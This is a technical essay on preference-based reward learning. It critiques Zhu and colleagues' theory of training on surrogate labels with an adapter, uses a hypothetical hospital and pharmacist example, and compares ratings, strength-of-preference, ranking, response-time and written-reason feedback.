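Zhu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a student doctor, who learns in basic training which details of a patient's question matter. They would not expect it of crowd workers with no medical background.

Image inclusion requires that for every distribution over answers the target policy gives to some prompt, the surrogate policy gives the same distribution to some prompt, possibly a different one. If $\mathcal X$ is the set of prompts, the condition is $\pi^\dagger(\mathcal X)\subseteq\tilde\pi(\mathcal X)$. For example, if the target policy orders blood tests for some patients, the student must also order them for some patients, though they may be the wrong ones.

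Finite-dimensional encoding requires that a few numbers be enough to describe all these distributions. There must be a simplex $V$ in $D$-dimensional space, with $D+1$ corners (a triangle if $D=2$), and a one-to-one decoder $\phi$ that turns each point of $V$ into a distribution over answers and can produce every distribution that the surrogate policy uses. The decoder must also be bi-Lipschitz, so that distances between points and distances between the corresponding distributions stay within fixed multiples of each other. Without such a condition, a distribution over all texts of up to 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about $10^{470}$ free numbers, although sensible medical advice takes up very little of that space.

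The last condition, Lipschitz continuity, limits how sharply the target policy can distinguish between prompts that the surrogate policy treats almost alike. For some constant $L$,

$$d\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x_1),\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x_2)\big)\le L\,d\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x_1),\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x_2)\big).$$

The distance $d$ between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the largest value of $\beta\,|\log p(y)/q(y)|$ over all answers $y$. A single answer can therefore make $d$ large, even if that answer is rare in both distributions. This measure seems right for medication, where a rare answer may be the dangerous one.

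The shared level sets condition is stronger than the proof needs. The adapter takes the surrogate policy's output for a prompt and must return the target policy's output, so prompts with the same surrogate output must also have the same target output. The converse isn't required. If the student distinguishes two kinds of headache for which the experienced doctor gives the same advice, the adapter can map both to the same output. In their later conference slides, Zhu and colleagues replace both the first and last conditions with the Lipschitz inequality. When the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, the left-hand side must be zero too, so the inequality already implies the direction the adapter needs.

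This direction can easily fail, even in the paper's own example. Suppose a fourth patient has headaches only in the evening. The student would probably blame stress again and prescribe the same painkillers. The experienced doctor worries more about morning headaches, so might well agree with the painkillers this time. The student has then grouped two patients whom the experienced doctor would separate, and an adapter given only the student's groups can't determine which of them needs the blood test.

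### The adapter and its training

Under the four conditions, both policies are chains of the same parts:

$$\tilde\pi=\tilde\phi\circ\tilde\Theta\circ\tilde\tau,\qquad \pi^\dagger=\tilde\phi\circ\tilde\Theta\circ\bar\pi^\dagger\circ\tilde\tau.$$

The functions in each chain are applied from right to left. The encoder $\tilde\tau$ maps a prompt to $D+1$ nonnegative weights that sum to one. The linear layer $\tilde\Theta$ averages the corners of $V$ with these weights to get a point in $V$, and the decoder $\tilde\phi$ maps this point to a distribution over answers. The target policy adds only the adapter $\bar\pi^\dagger$, which changes the weights before they reach the linear layer.

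With $D=2$, the three corners might stand for reassurance, painkillers and further tests. If the student's weights for a morning headache are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the adapter could change them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The corners in the theorem need not be this easy to interpret.

The surrogate policy gives the same distribution for all prompts that the encoder maps to the same weights. By the first condition, the target policy also gives a single distribution for these prompts, which is the one the adapter should produce. Image inclusion guarantees that the surrogate's decoder can already produce this distribution, so an adapter exists. The Lipschitz conditions make the adapter's output change gradually with its input, so labels for one prompt are also informative about similar ones.

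Zhu and colleagues train the chain in two stages. In the first, they fit the encoder, linear layer and decoder to the surrogate comparisons by minimising the direct preference loss of Rafailov and colleagues,

$$-\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right),$$

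where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. In the second stage they freeze these three parts, insert the adapter and minimise the same loss on the target comparisons, changing only the adapter. They acknowledge that training on both datasets together could be more efficient. Keeping the stages apart makes it possible to count the target labels that the adapter needs and compare them with the number for a policy that learns from scratch.

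The slides add a toy example, the tempered softmax. A prompt is five random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and there are three possible answers. The target policy reduces the five numbers to one and computes the three probabilities from it, so $D=1$. The surrogate policy divides the target's log-probabilities by $T=5$, then rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to one. If the target gives the answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the surrogate gives them 49%, 31% and 20%.

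The surrogate in this example is about the easiest an adapter could face, although Zhu and colleagues call the example real-world. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, the surrogate labeller's reward gaps are the target's divided by five, so it picks the better answer 60% of the time where the target labeller picks it 88% of the time. The surrogate labeller is then less consistent but ranks the answers in the same order, and the adapter only has to multiply its log-odds by five.

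Even here, image inclusion may hold in theory but not in a finite dataset. Suppose the single number has a standard normal distribution and the log-odds are proportional to it. To match the target's distribution at a value of 1, the surrogate needs a prompt with a value of 5. About a third of prompts lie beyond 1 in either direction, but only one in 1.7 million lies beyond 5. A set of 60,000 surrogate comparisons would probably contain no prompts beyond 5, so the decoder would have to extrapolate to distributions as sharp as the target's.

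The 2024 preprint contains no experiments, and its conclusion describes an empirical evaluation as ongoing work. The abstract of the version Zhu and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 doesn't mention experimental results either.

### How many target labels the theorems ask for

The two main theorems each give a number of target labels that is enough for the training loss to be a reliable guide. More precisely, with high probability, no policy in the class has an average loss on the labels that differs from its expected loss on new ones by more than $\epsilon$. For the adapter, with the other parts known, this number grows like

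$$\frac{D}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{96\,K L_a\sqrt D}{\epsilon}\right)^{D}\log\frac{96\,K\sqrt D}{\epsilon},$$

and for a policy that learns without a surrogate, it grows like

$$\frac{D'}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{48\,K L_a E'\sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon}\right)^{D'}\log\frac{48\,K L_a E'\sqrt{D'}}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $L_a$ is the Lipschitz constant of the adapter, $K$ combines those of the decoder and the linear layer, and $E'$ is another constant. Both formulas omit a smaller term for the probability of failure. The important change is from $D$ to $D'$, the dimension of a general-purpose embedding. Such an embedding is a list of numbers that an existing model computes from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues assume that $D'$ is much larger than $D$.

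The dimension appears in the exponent because of how the proof counts functions. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function, one can divide its input space into small cells and record one value for each. With ten cells along each axis, two dimensions need 100 cells and ten dimensions need ten billion. If each cell can take one of $M$ values, there are $M^{\text{cells}}$ possible functions. The number of labels needed to choose among them grows with the logarithm of that count, which is the number of cells times $\log M$.

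With all constants set to 1, $D=2$, $D'=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about $3\times10^{9}$ labels with the surrogate and $5\times10^{35}$ without it. Guessing every preference at random gives a loss of 0.69, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is not especially demanding. The hospital group has 400 labels, but even an adapter with $D=1$ would need about 660,000.

These formulas describe how the number of labels required scales, but they can't be used to decide how many to buy. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number required by about 16 when $D=2$ and by about 4,100 when $D'=10$.

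Setting the constants to 1 is also optimistic. Suppose a thousand questions have ideal answer distributions that are all equally far apart. A thousand points in a plane can't all be equally far apart, and even in the best arrangement some pairs are roughly 30 times as far apart as others. The decoder's Lipschitz constants have to account for that distortion, so they tend to be large when $D$ is small.

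### Does the comparison prove a saving?

Both theorems give sufficient numbers of labels. Comparing these numbers doesn't prove that the surrogate saves labels, because a method without it might succeed with fewer labels than its theorem guarantees are enough. To prove a saving, Zhu and colleagues would also need a lower bound showing that every method without the surrogate needs more labels than are sufficient with it.

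Stronger assumptions about the reward greatly reduce the number of target labels needed without a surrogate. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with a linear structure, the number of human labels grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and only polynomially in the number of features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, by Yao, He and Gastpar, gives the classical rate for estimating a reward from $d$ features with $n$ samples, where the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to $d/n$. With ten features and a constant of 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 labels. The three results measure error differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 100 and $5\times10^{35}$ shows how much the label requirement depends on what one assumes about the reward.

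The rate of $d/n$ is a minimax rate, which means that no method can do better in the worst case. Proving that surrogate preferences save target labels in Zhu and colleagues' setting would require a similar lower bound. One probably exists, since classical lower bounds for learning arbitrary Lipschitz functions also grow exponentially with the dimension. The saving is therefore plausible for the very broad class of policies in the theorem, but this doesn't establish whether it holds for the narrower class that a pretrained language model can learn quickly.

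The policy without a surrogate is also a weak baseline. It has to learn everything from a general-purpose embedding, which, according to the paper, may suit the task badly. In practice, a developer with 400 target labels and no surrogate would freeze a pretrained model and train a small output layer on its features. If this does as well as an adapter on top of the surrogate's features, the 60,000 surrogate comparisons have saved no target labels, whatever the theorems imply about learning from scratch.

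### When the first stage is only approximately right

The bound for the adapter assumes that the first stage found the encoder, linear layer and decoder exactly. Zhu and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation when the surrogate dataset is much larger than the target dataset. Its accuracy depends on how the adapter changes small errors. In the tempered example, the adapter multiplies log-odds by five, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5, which can turn a probability of 50% into 62%. The adapter can correct an error that is the same for all prompts with the same weights. But if the encoder mistakenly gives two prompts the same weights, more target labels won't separate them.

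More surrogate data may not make the first stage exact either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* (2025) examines direct preference training when the policy comes from a limited family of functions. Training then finds the closest reward function that the family can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appeared in the data. A chain with a narrow middle is such a family. If most of the hospital's 60,000 comparisons concern routine questions, the first stage will fit those best and may distort the judge's preferences about drug interactions, even with ten times as much data in the same proportions.

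### Raters who miss a drug interaction

Suppose the surrogate raters don't know that ibuprofen is risky for patients on warfarin. One patient takes warfarin and another takes cetirizine, a hay-fever tablet, and both ask about ibuprofen for a headache. Of two possible answers, only one warns about bleeding. Pharmacists prefer the answer with the warning 95% of the time for the first patient and 5% of the time for the second. The raters have the same preference in both cases.

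If the encoder learns only this preference, the adapter receives the same input for both patients and must return the same output. With equally many questions of each kind, its best prediction is 50% for both, which gives a loss of 0.69. Increasing the number of target labels from 400 to four million would not lower this loss. A model that could distinguish the patients would reach 0.20.

A surrogate policy partly avoids this problem because real answers name the drug. It writes "warfarin" in one answer and "cetirizine" in the other, so its two distributions differ and an exact encoder has to preserve the difference. The adapter can then learn to treat warfarin differently. But an encoding that keeps every drug's name needs many more than two dimensions, and the adapter still needs target labels from pharmacists for each dangerous combination that the raters missed.

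The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they must hold for every prompt. If the raters miss interactions in 2% of questions and judge the other 98% well, the surrogate does not meet the conditions but may still save many labels. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm comes from the 2%, which for interactions could be most of the total harm.

### Raters who favour long answers

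Raters who care only about length have a reward of $c\cdot\text{length}(y)$, so their policy is the reference policy with the same tilt towards long answers for every prompt. Undoing the tilt recovers the reference policy exactly. Two prompts therefore have the same distribution over answers under the surrogate policy only if they have the same distribution under the reference policy, which the developers had before collecting any comparisons. The 60,000 labels would add only the size of $c$, which has nothing to do with medication.

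A more realistic rater judges the content correctly but adds a bonus for length, so that $\tilde r=r^\dagger+c\cdot\text{length}(y)$. Since the bonus depends only on the answer, prompts that are alike for the raters are also alike for the pharmacists, and the adapter has a consistent error to correct. But image inclusion can fail. Suppose the target policy's log-odds of giving a long answer over a short one range from −3 to 3 across all questions, and the bonus adds 2. The surrogate's log-odds then range from −1 to 5. On the questions where pharmacists most want a short answer, the target policy gives the long one 5% of the time, but the surrogate never gives it less than 27% of the time, so the first stage gives the decoder no examples of what it should produce for those questions.

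Subtracting a length term from the reward would remove this bias and require estimating only one number from the target labels. The adapter in the theorem can't do this in general, because its input is a summary of the prompt, which doesn't include the length of an individual answer.

### Raters who give wrong answers on purpose

One kind of adversarial rater can meet the conditions. Raters who always choose the answer that pharmacists would reject have a reward of $-r^\dagger$. With two possible answers and a neutral reference policy, their policy swaps the target's probabilities, so 90% becomes 10%. The swap is perfectly smooth and leaves the groups of prompts unchanged. If the target's range of probabilities is symmetric, image inclusion also holds. Such raters are as informative as honest ones, although they agree with the pharmacists less than half the time. Zhu and colleagues' view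 that developers can't expect Lipschitz continuity from adversarial raters, or from anonymous crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, is still a sensible default.

Adversarial raters do damage when they reverse their choices on only some questions, judge the rest honestly, and leave no sign of which is which. If they prefer the careful answer with 30% probability, the pharmacists' probability may be 30% or 70%, and no adapter can recover it from the raters' probability alone. Raters who toss a coin for every pair are worse still, because their choices make every answer look equally good.

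The agreement rate is a poor test of whether a surrogate meets the conditions. Raters who favour long answers can agree with pharmacists on most pairs without providing any medical information. Consistent saboteurs provide a great deal of it, even though they agree with pharmacists on few pairs. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf et al.) similarly found that strong agreement between synthetic and human labels was not necessary for similar policy performance, in experiments that trained agents on comparisons of their behaviour.

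### From policies to reward models

The theorems concern policies, but each policy also defines a reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The basic idea therefore carries over. Let $h(x,y)$ be the features that a reward model computes for a prompt and an answer after training on surrogate labels. A small function $g$ of these features can reproduce the target reward if

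$$r^\dagger(x,y)=g\big(h(x,y)\big)+f(x).$$

If two answers to the same question have the same features, they must be equally good for the pharmacists. This looks like Prentice's requirement, with features in place of a clinical marker.

The policy theorem's image inclusion condition does not apply in its original form, because a reward model outputs one number and has no decoder for whole distributions over texts. Instead, the surrogate data must cover answers similar to those the model will score. The adapter can also take individual answers as input, so it can now easily subtract a length bonus.

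A reward model can lose information more easily than a policy. A policy must keep track of the word "warfarin" because it has to write it. A reward model that learns from raters who ignore drug interactions can predict all their choices without the drug's name, so training does not require the network to keep the name in its features. The pretrained network may preserve it anyway, but the surrogate labels do not guarantee this.

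The danger is greatest when the adapter receives only the surrogate's final score. Such an adapter can still correct some biases. In the invented pilot, multiplying the judge's log-odds by 2.7 and subtracting 0.5 would change its preferences from 72%, 61% and 46% to about 89%, 67% and 28%, close to the pharmacists' 90%, 60% and 30%. But the adapter could not distinguish the warfarin patient from the cetirizine patient if the judge has the same preference for both.

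For reward models, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a more direct measure of success than the loss, namely the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. The argument is short. A model can reverse a pair only if its error in the reward gap is at least as large as the true gap. Every reversed pair therefore has a true gap smaller than some threshold $k$, or an error of at least $k$. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error that large is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$. This gives

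$$\Pr(\text{right order})\;\ge\;\Pr\big(|\text{true gap}|\ge k\big)-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the gap}}{k^2}$$

for every positive $k$. If 80% of pairs have a true gap of at least 1 and the mean squared error is 0.3, the model orders at least half of the pairs correctly. Reducing the error to 0.1 raises this guarantee to 70%.

The paper then bounds the mean squared error by the complexity of the class of reward functions, divided by a measure of how well the comparisons connect the answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the model can tolerate larger errors when the true gaps are larger, and makes smaller errors when the comparisons are better connected. A small adapter on frozen features would lower the complexity term, which suggests a way to prove a version of Zhu and colleagues' theorem for reward models. Such a proof would also have to account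 for errors in the frozen features, which do not shrink as target labels accumulate.

### Proposed checks on double-labelled data

The following checks are proposals; no theorem or experiment supports them. The hospital group could run them on the 400 double-labelled pairs from its pilot.

To test whether the judge gives similar scores to cases that the pharmacists treat differently, the group can compare the pharmacists' choices on pairs where the judge is about equally confident. Suppose there are 80 pairs where the judge gives the more cautious answer a 65–75% chance, and the patient takes an interacting drug in half of them. If the pharmacists choose the cautious answer in 37 of the 40 pairs with an interaction and in 22 of the other 40, the difference is about 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 55. The judge's score then omits something the pharmacists consider important,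 and no adapter that sees only the score can restore it. The group should then repeat the test with the reward model's features, matching pairs on those features as well as on score. A difference of 10 points would be too small to detect with 80 pairs.

The group can look for such failures more efficiently by writing pairs of questions that have the same two answers but differ in one detail, such as warfarin in one and cetirizine in the other. The judge can label thousands of these pairs at little cost. When the detail could matter but the judge's preference barely changes, a pharmacist labels both versions. The pharmacists therefore spend their time on the cases most likely to break the Lipschitz condition. Because the group chose these cases for their difficulty, it can't use them to estimate how often the judge fails on ordinary questions.

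To check coverage, the group can list the kinds of answer that pharmacists strongly prefer for at least some questions, such as a two-line instruction to call an ambulance, and then see whether the judge ever prefers each kind. If the judge never prefers one of them, the surrogate comparisons contain no examples of that preference, and the group will have to supply them from target labels.

Last, the group checks whether training on the judge's labels helps at all. It trains the same small adapter on frozen features from three models: the reward model trained on the judge's labels, the original pretrained model, and a reward model trained on the judge's labels after random shuffling. Each adapter gets 100, 200 and then 320 target labels, and the group measures accuracy by cross-validation on the 400 pairs. If the features from the first model do no better than the other two sets, the judge's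 labels have added nothing to the pretrained model. If they do better at 100 labels but then stop improving while accuracy with the pretrained features keeps rising, training on the judge's labels has probably erased distinctions that the pharmacists make. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so only a fairly large gap between the curves would be convincing.

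## Asking annotators for more than a choice between two answers

Reading two answers about warfarin and ibuprofen is most of the work of judging them, but a pharmacist who only clicks on the better one records little of that judgment. The hospital group could also ask the pharmacist for ratings, a strength of preference or a reason, which would take only a little more effort. These labels still come from the pharmacist, so they avoid the AI judge's biases, although a new question can introduce other biases.

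### The information in a comparison and in two ratings

Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between answers A and B, and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that the pharmacist picks A. Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines $\Delta$: if independent labels have a total information of $I$, the best estimate of $\Delta$ has a variance of about $1/I$. Let $y$ be 1 if the pharmacist picks A and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ is then $y-p$, and the variance of this derivative is the information in one comparison:

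$$I_{\text{comparison}}=p(1-p).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison provides $p(1-p)$ of Fisher information about the reward gap between two answers, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator picks the better one. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.0475 at $p=0.95$, so a hundred comparisons estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Large gaps are therefore hard to tell apart. A pharmacist choosing between a careful answer and a dangerous one picks the careful answer 95% of the time if the gap is 3 and 99% of the time if it is 5. The difference still matters because, under a KL penalty, the size of the gap determines how often the trained policy gives the dangerous answer.

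Now suppose the pharmacist rates both answers, and each rating equals the reward plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$, in log-odds units. The difference between the ratings has variance $2s^2$, so its information is

$$I_{\text{ratings}}=\frac{1}{2s^2},$$

whatever the gap. The two ratings are more informative than one comparison when $s$ is below $1/\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$, which is about 1.4 at $p=0.5$ and 3.2 at $p=0.95$.

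The advantage on lopsided pairs comes from the size of the gap, which a click leaves out. Bradley–Terry choices behave as if the pharmacist perceived the gap with logistic noise and reported only its sign. Reporting the perceived gap would provide information of 1/3 at every $p$. A click keeps 75% of that information for an evenly matched pair, but only 14% at $p=0.95$.

This assumes a shared, stable scale. If different pharmacists rate A and B, and their personal rating levels vary with standard deviation $u$, the information falls to $1/(2(s^2+u^2))$. With $s=1$ and $u=1.5$, it drops from 0.5 to 0.15, below that of a single comparison of evenly matched answers. The group can avoid this by having one pharmacist rate both answers in the same sitting. Rounding on a coarse scale also loses information. If one point on a five-point scale is worth two log-odds units, rounding adds about a third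 to the variance of each rating. If two good answers both get a 5, more ratings won't recover the gap between them.

To find $s$, the group could have pharmacists rate 50 answers twice, a week apart. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.85 points, the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If one extra point raises the log-odds of choosing an answer by 1.5, $s$ is 0.9, and rating is better than choosing between two answers unless it takes much longer.

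### Scoring is often noisier than comparing

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to score items one at a time or to choose between two. The researchers then converted the scores into choices by taking the higher-scored of two consecutive items, and counted a tie as half an error.

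| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
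| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

For taglines and search results there was no correct answer, so "errors" are disagreements between participants.

People made fewer errors and took less time comparing items than scoring them in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by privately scoring both and subtracting. If they did, their scores would contain at least as much information as their choices.

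The experiments show that scores are noisier, but not that they are less informative, because converting scores to choices discards the main advantage of scoring, the size of the gaps between scores. The paper also proves bounds on the estimation error. With $d$ items and $n$ labels, the average squared error per item grows like $d\sigma^2/n$ for both methods, where $\sigma$ is the method's noise. However, the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so they can show which method is more accurate only in the most extreme cases. Shah and colleagues instead recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers, and report that comparing gave more accurate estimates in the tasks where its noise was low enough.

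Scoring took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long as choosing. Accounting for labelling time lowers the break-even noise for evenly matched answers from 1.4 to between 1.2 and 0.7. Pharmacists have to read both answers carefully either way, so their times would probably differ less. They may also score medical advice more consistently than crowd workers estimate the distance between two cities.

### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

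In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared ratings with preferences as training data for reward models. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose between the answers on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave written reasons. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

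When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The choices therefore captured differences that the five-point scale missed. Across all pairs, the strength of preference correlated with the difference in helpfulness ratings at 0.90. But annotators gave the ratings first and may have chosen an answer to match.

Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of their preferences. Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then removed pairs where even these differed widely or where their average was near zero. Some of the rise comes from the selection itself, since keeping the three closest of five random guesses would also increase agreement. The filters removed about three in ten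 pairs, leaving 7,118. A group with only 400 pairs could hardly spare that share, and the filters remove near-ties, where a single choice gives the most information about the gap between the two answers.

The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on the 2,985 answer pairs of RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
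| Bradley–Terry, choices only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Strength as a weight, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the last model's weights raised its score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024. An accuracy of 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, so ratings and weighted preferences performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Combining the formats gave a small further gain. The training set had 6,766 pairs with several labels each, so the results may not hold for a few hundred pairs.

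### Strength of preference

The losses in this comparison use the strength $m$ in different ways, with $m=1$ for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If $\Delta$ is the model's reward for the chosen answer minus its reward for the rejected one, they are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{weight}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The weighted loss has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data. The margin loss treats a gap of 3 on such a pair as ordinary training treats a gap of zero. The derivative of the loss shows how hard training pushes the two scores apart when $m=3$:

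| Loss | Push when the gap is 1 | Push when the gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Strength as a weight | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Strength as a margin | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The margin loss keeps widening the gap between two answers' scores after the model has clearly separated them. This makes sense only if three steps on the questionnaire correspond to roughly three log-odds units. The weighted loss doesn't need that assumption, which may be why it did better on RewardBench.

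Developers can also turn the strength into a target probability $t$, known as a soft target, and minimise

$$-t\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\Delta=\log\frac{t}{1-t}$. That gap is 0.62 for a "slightly better" label with a target of 65%, and 2.94 for a "much better" label with a target of 95%. Unlike the margin and weighted losses, this loss also reduces a gap that has grown too large. Developers can also keep near-ties by giving them a target of 50%.

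Strength labels are ambiguous when "much better" can mean either that the annotator is certain of the choice or that the difference is important. A pharmacist may be certain that one answer is slightly clearer, or unsure whether another contains a fatal error. The reward gap in a Bradley–Terry model represents certainty about the choice. The questionnaire should specify which one annotators are rating. Giving "much better" pairs three times the weight also makes subtle pairs count for less, and the group may need a pharmacist most for those.

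### Rankings of several answers

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. For $k$ answers in ranked order, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r_j}}.$$

A ranking of four answers implies six pairwise preferences, but these aren't independent. If the answers are evenly matched, the full ranking is as informative as about 3.8 independent comparisons, and a choice of the best answer alone is as informative as 1.5. Training on all six pairs as if they were independent therefore overstates the evidence by more than half.

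Rankings are still efficient if reading takes most of the time. A pharmacist who reads four answers as two separate pairs provides two comparisons, while ranking four answers provides the equivalent of 3.8. But all four ranked answers belong to the same question, so a fixed amount of reading covers half as many questions.

Theory suggests that the gain from showing annotators more options is limited. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses choices of the best item from a small set and finds that the size of the set changes the error only by constant factors, without changing the rate at which it falls as labels accumulate. The paper also cites research on human memory and judgment that recommends no more than seven options at a time, and notes that choices become noisier as the number of options rises. The Plackett–Luce model has no term for this extra noise. If a pharmacist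 chooses the best answer carefully but orders the rest in a hurry, developers should train only on the top choice.

### Response time

A quick choice is often an easy one, so response time could provide some of the information missing from a click. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, formalizes this relationship. Evidence starts at zero, moves towards the better answer at an average speed $v$ with random noise of variance 1 per unit of time, and triggers a choice when it reaches $a$ or $-a$. The choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry, with $\Delta=2av$.

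In this model the loss for one choice is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{y\Delta}{2}+\frac{t\,\Delta^2}{8a^2},$$

where $y$ is now 1 or $-1$ and $t$ is the decision time. The second term penalises a large gap more when the labeller was slow. The choice and the time together have an information of $(2p-1)/(2\Delta)$. For evenly matched answers this tends to 0.25, the same as for the choice alone. At $p=0.95$ it is 0.153, more than three times the information in the choice. Response time would thus help with the same lopsided pairs as ratings, at no extra labelling cost.

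$t$ must contain only the time spent deciding, but a pharmacist may take two minutes to read the answers and check an interaction table, and a few seconds to decide. If $t$ included the reading time, long answers would look like close calls. Worse, a tired labeller who clicks without reading would appear to have a very strong preference. *ResponseRank* reduces the effect of differences between labellers and tasks by using signals like $t$ only to rank comparisons within groups of similar ones. The hospital group could hide the buttons until the pharmacist has marked both answers as read, but many pharmacists will already have decided by then.

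### Written reasons

A labeller's reason identifies which difference between two answers mattered to them. The simplest way to use reasons is to train a language model to write the reason and then name the better answer. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained this way scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained to name only the better answer. One likely cause of the lower score is that the loss covers every word of the explanation, so the choice is only a small part of it. The team cautions that other data might lead to a different conclusion, because its data were general-purpose and its annotators wrote without a fixed structure.

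Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use reasons to restrict which features can explain a choice. Their method, ReCouPLe, learns to reward recordings of a simulated robot arm. A trained network turns each recording $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and a fixed language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors $\theta$ and $\psi$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

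$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Suppose the two coordinates of $\phi$ are size and redness, a large red cube has the vector (2, 1), a small blue one has (1, −1), and $\theta$ is (1, 1). The reward gap is 3, of which 1 comes from size and 2 from colour. If the colours are swapped, the large blue cube gets a reward of 1 and the small red one gets 2, so the model wrongly ranks the small cube higher. The reason "the cube is larger" has the vector (1, 0). One loss term trains the size part of the reward to explain the choice by itself. Another penalises the squared gap from everything else, here $2^2$, which pushes the effect of colour towards zero. A third term keeps the part along the reason from becoming the whole reward.

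In the experiments, the larger cube always had the same colour within each training task, and the test swapped the colours. In a task where the arm had to pick up the larger cube, a Bradley–Terry model trained on that task ordered 54.0% of the test pairs correctly, and one trained on two tasks reached 60.0%. ReCouPLe reached 82.0% with a reason for every training pair, 76.7% with reasons for half the pairs, and 78.3% with reasons for only 25%. These are averages over three training runs. The lower score at 50% than at 25% suggests that differences of a few points are noise, but the gain over the models without reasons is much larger.

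Fewer comparisons were also needed when annotators gave reasons. With 200 comparisons per task and a reason for each, ReCouPLe scored 73.3% on the picking task, while the two-task Bradley–Terry model scored 69.3% with 2,000. On a task of placing the cube in a bin, ReCouPLe scored 74.7% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 76.7%.

These were robot tasks in which a program generated both the preferences and the reasons, and the cube tasks had a single reason that was always correct. Medical answers are harder, because pharmacists might prefer the answer with the bleeding warning even though the other is friendlier, but the squared penalty would require the two answers to be equally friendly. Hwang and colleagues have a looser variant that only encourages the part along the reason to outweigh the rest. It scored just 63.3% on the picking task with swapped colours, but after training with varied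 reasons it scored 62.7% on a new task, compared with 54.7% for the model without reasons. For the hospital group, 25% would mean writing reasons for 100 of its 400 training pairs, which is little enough work to try.

### When text is at least as informative as a reward

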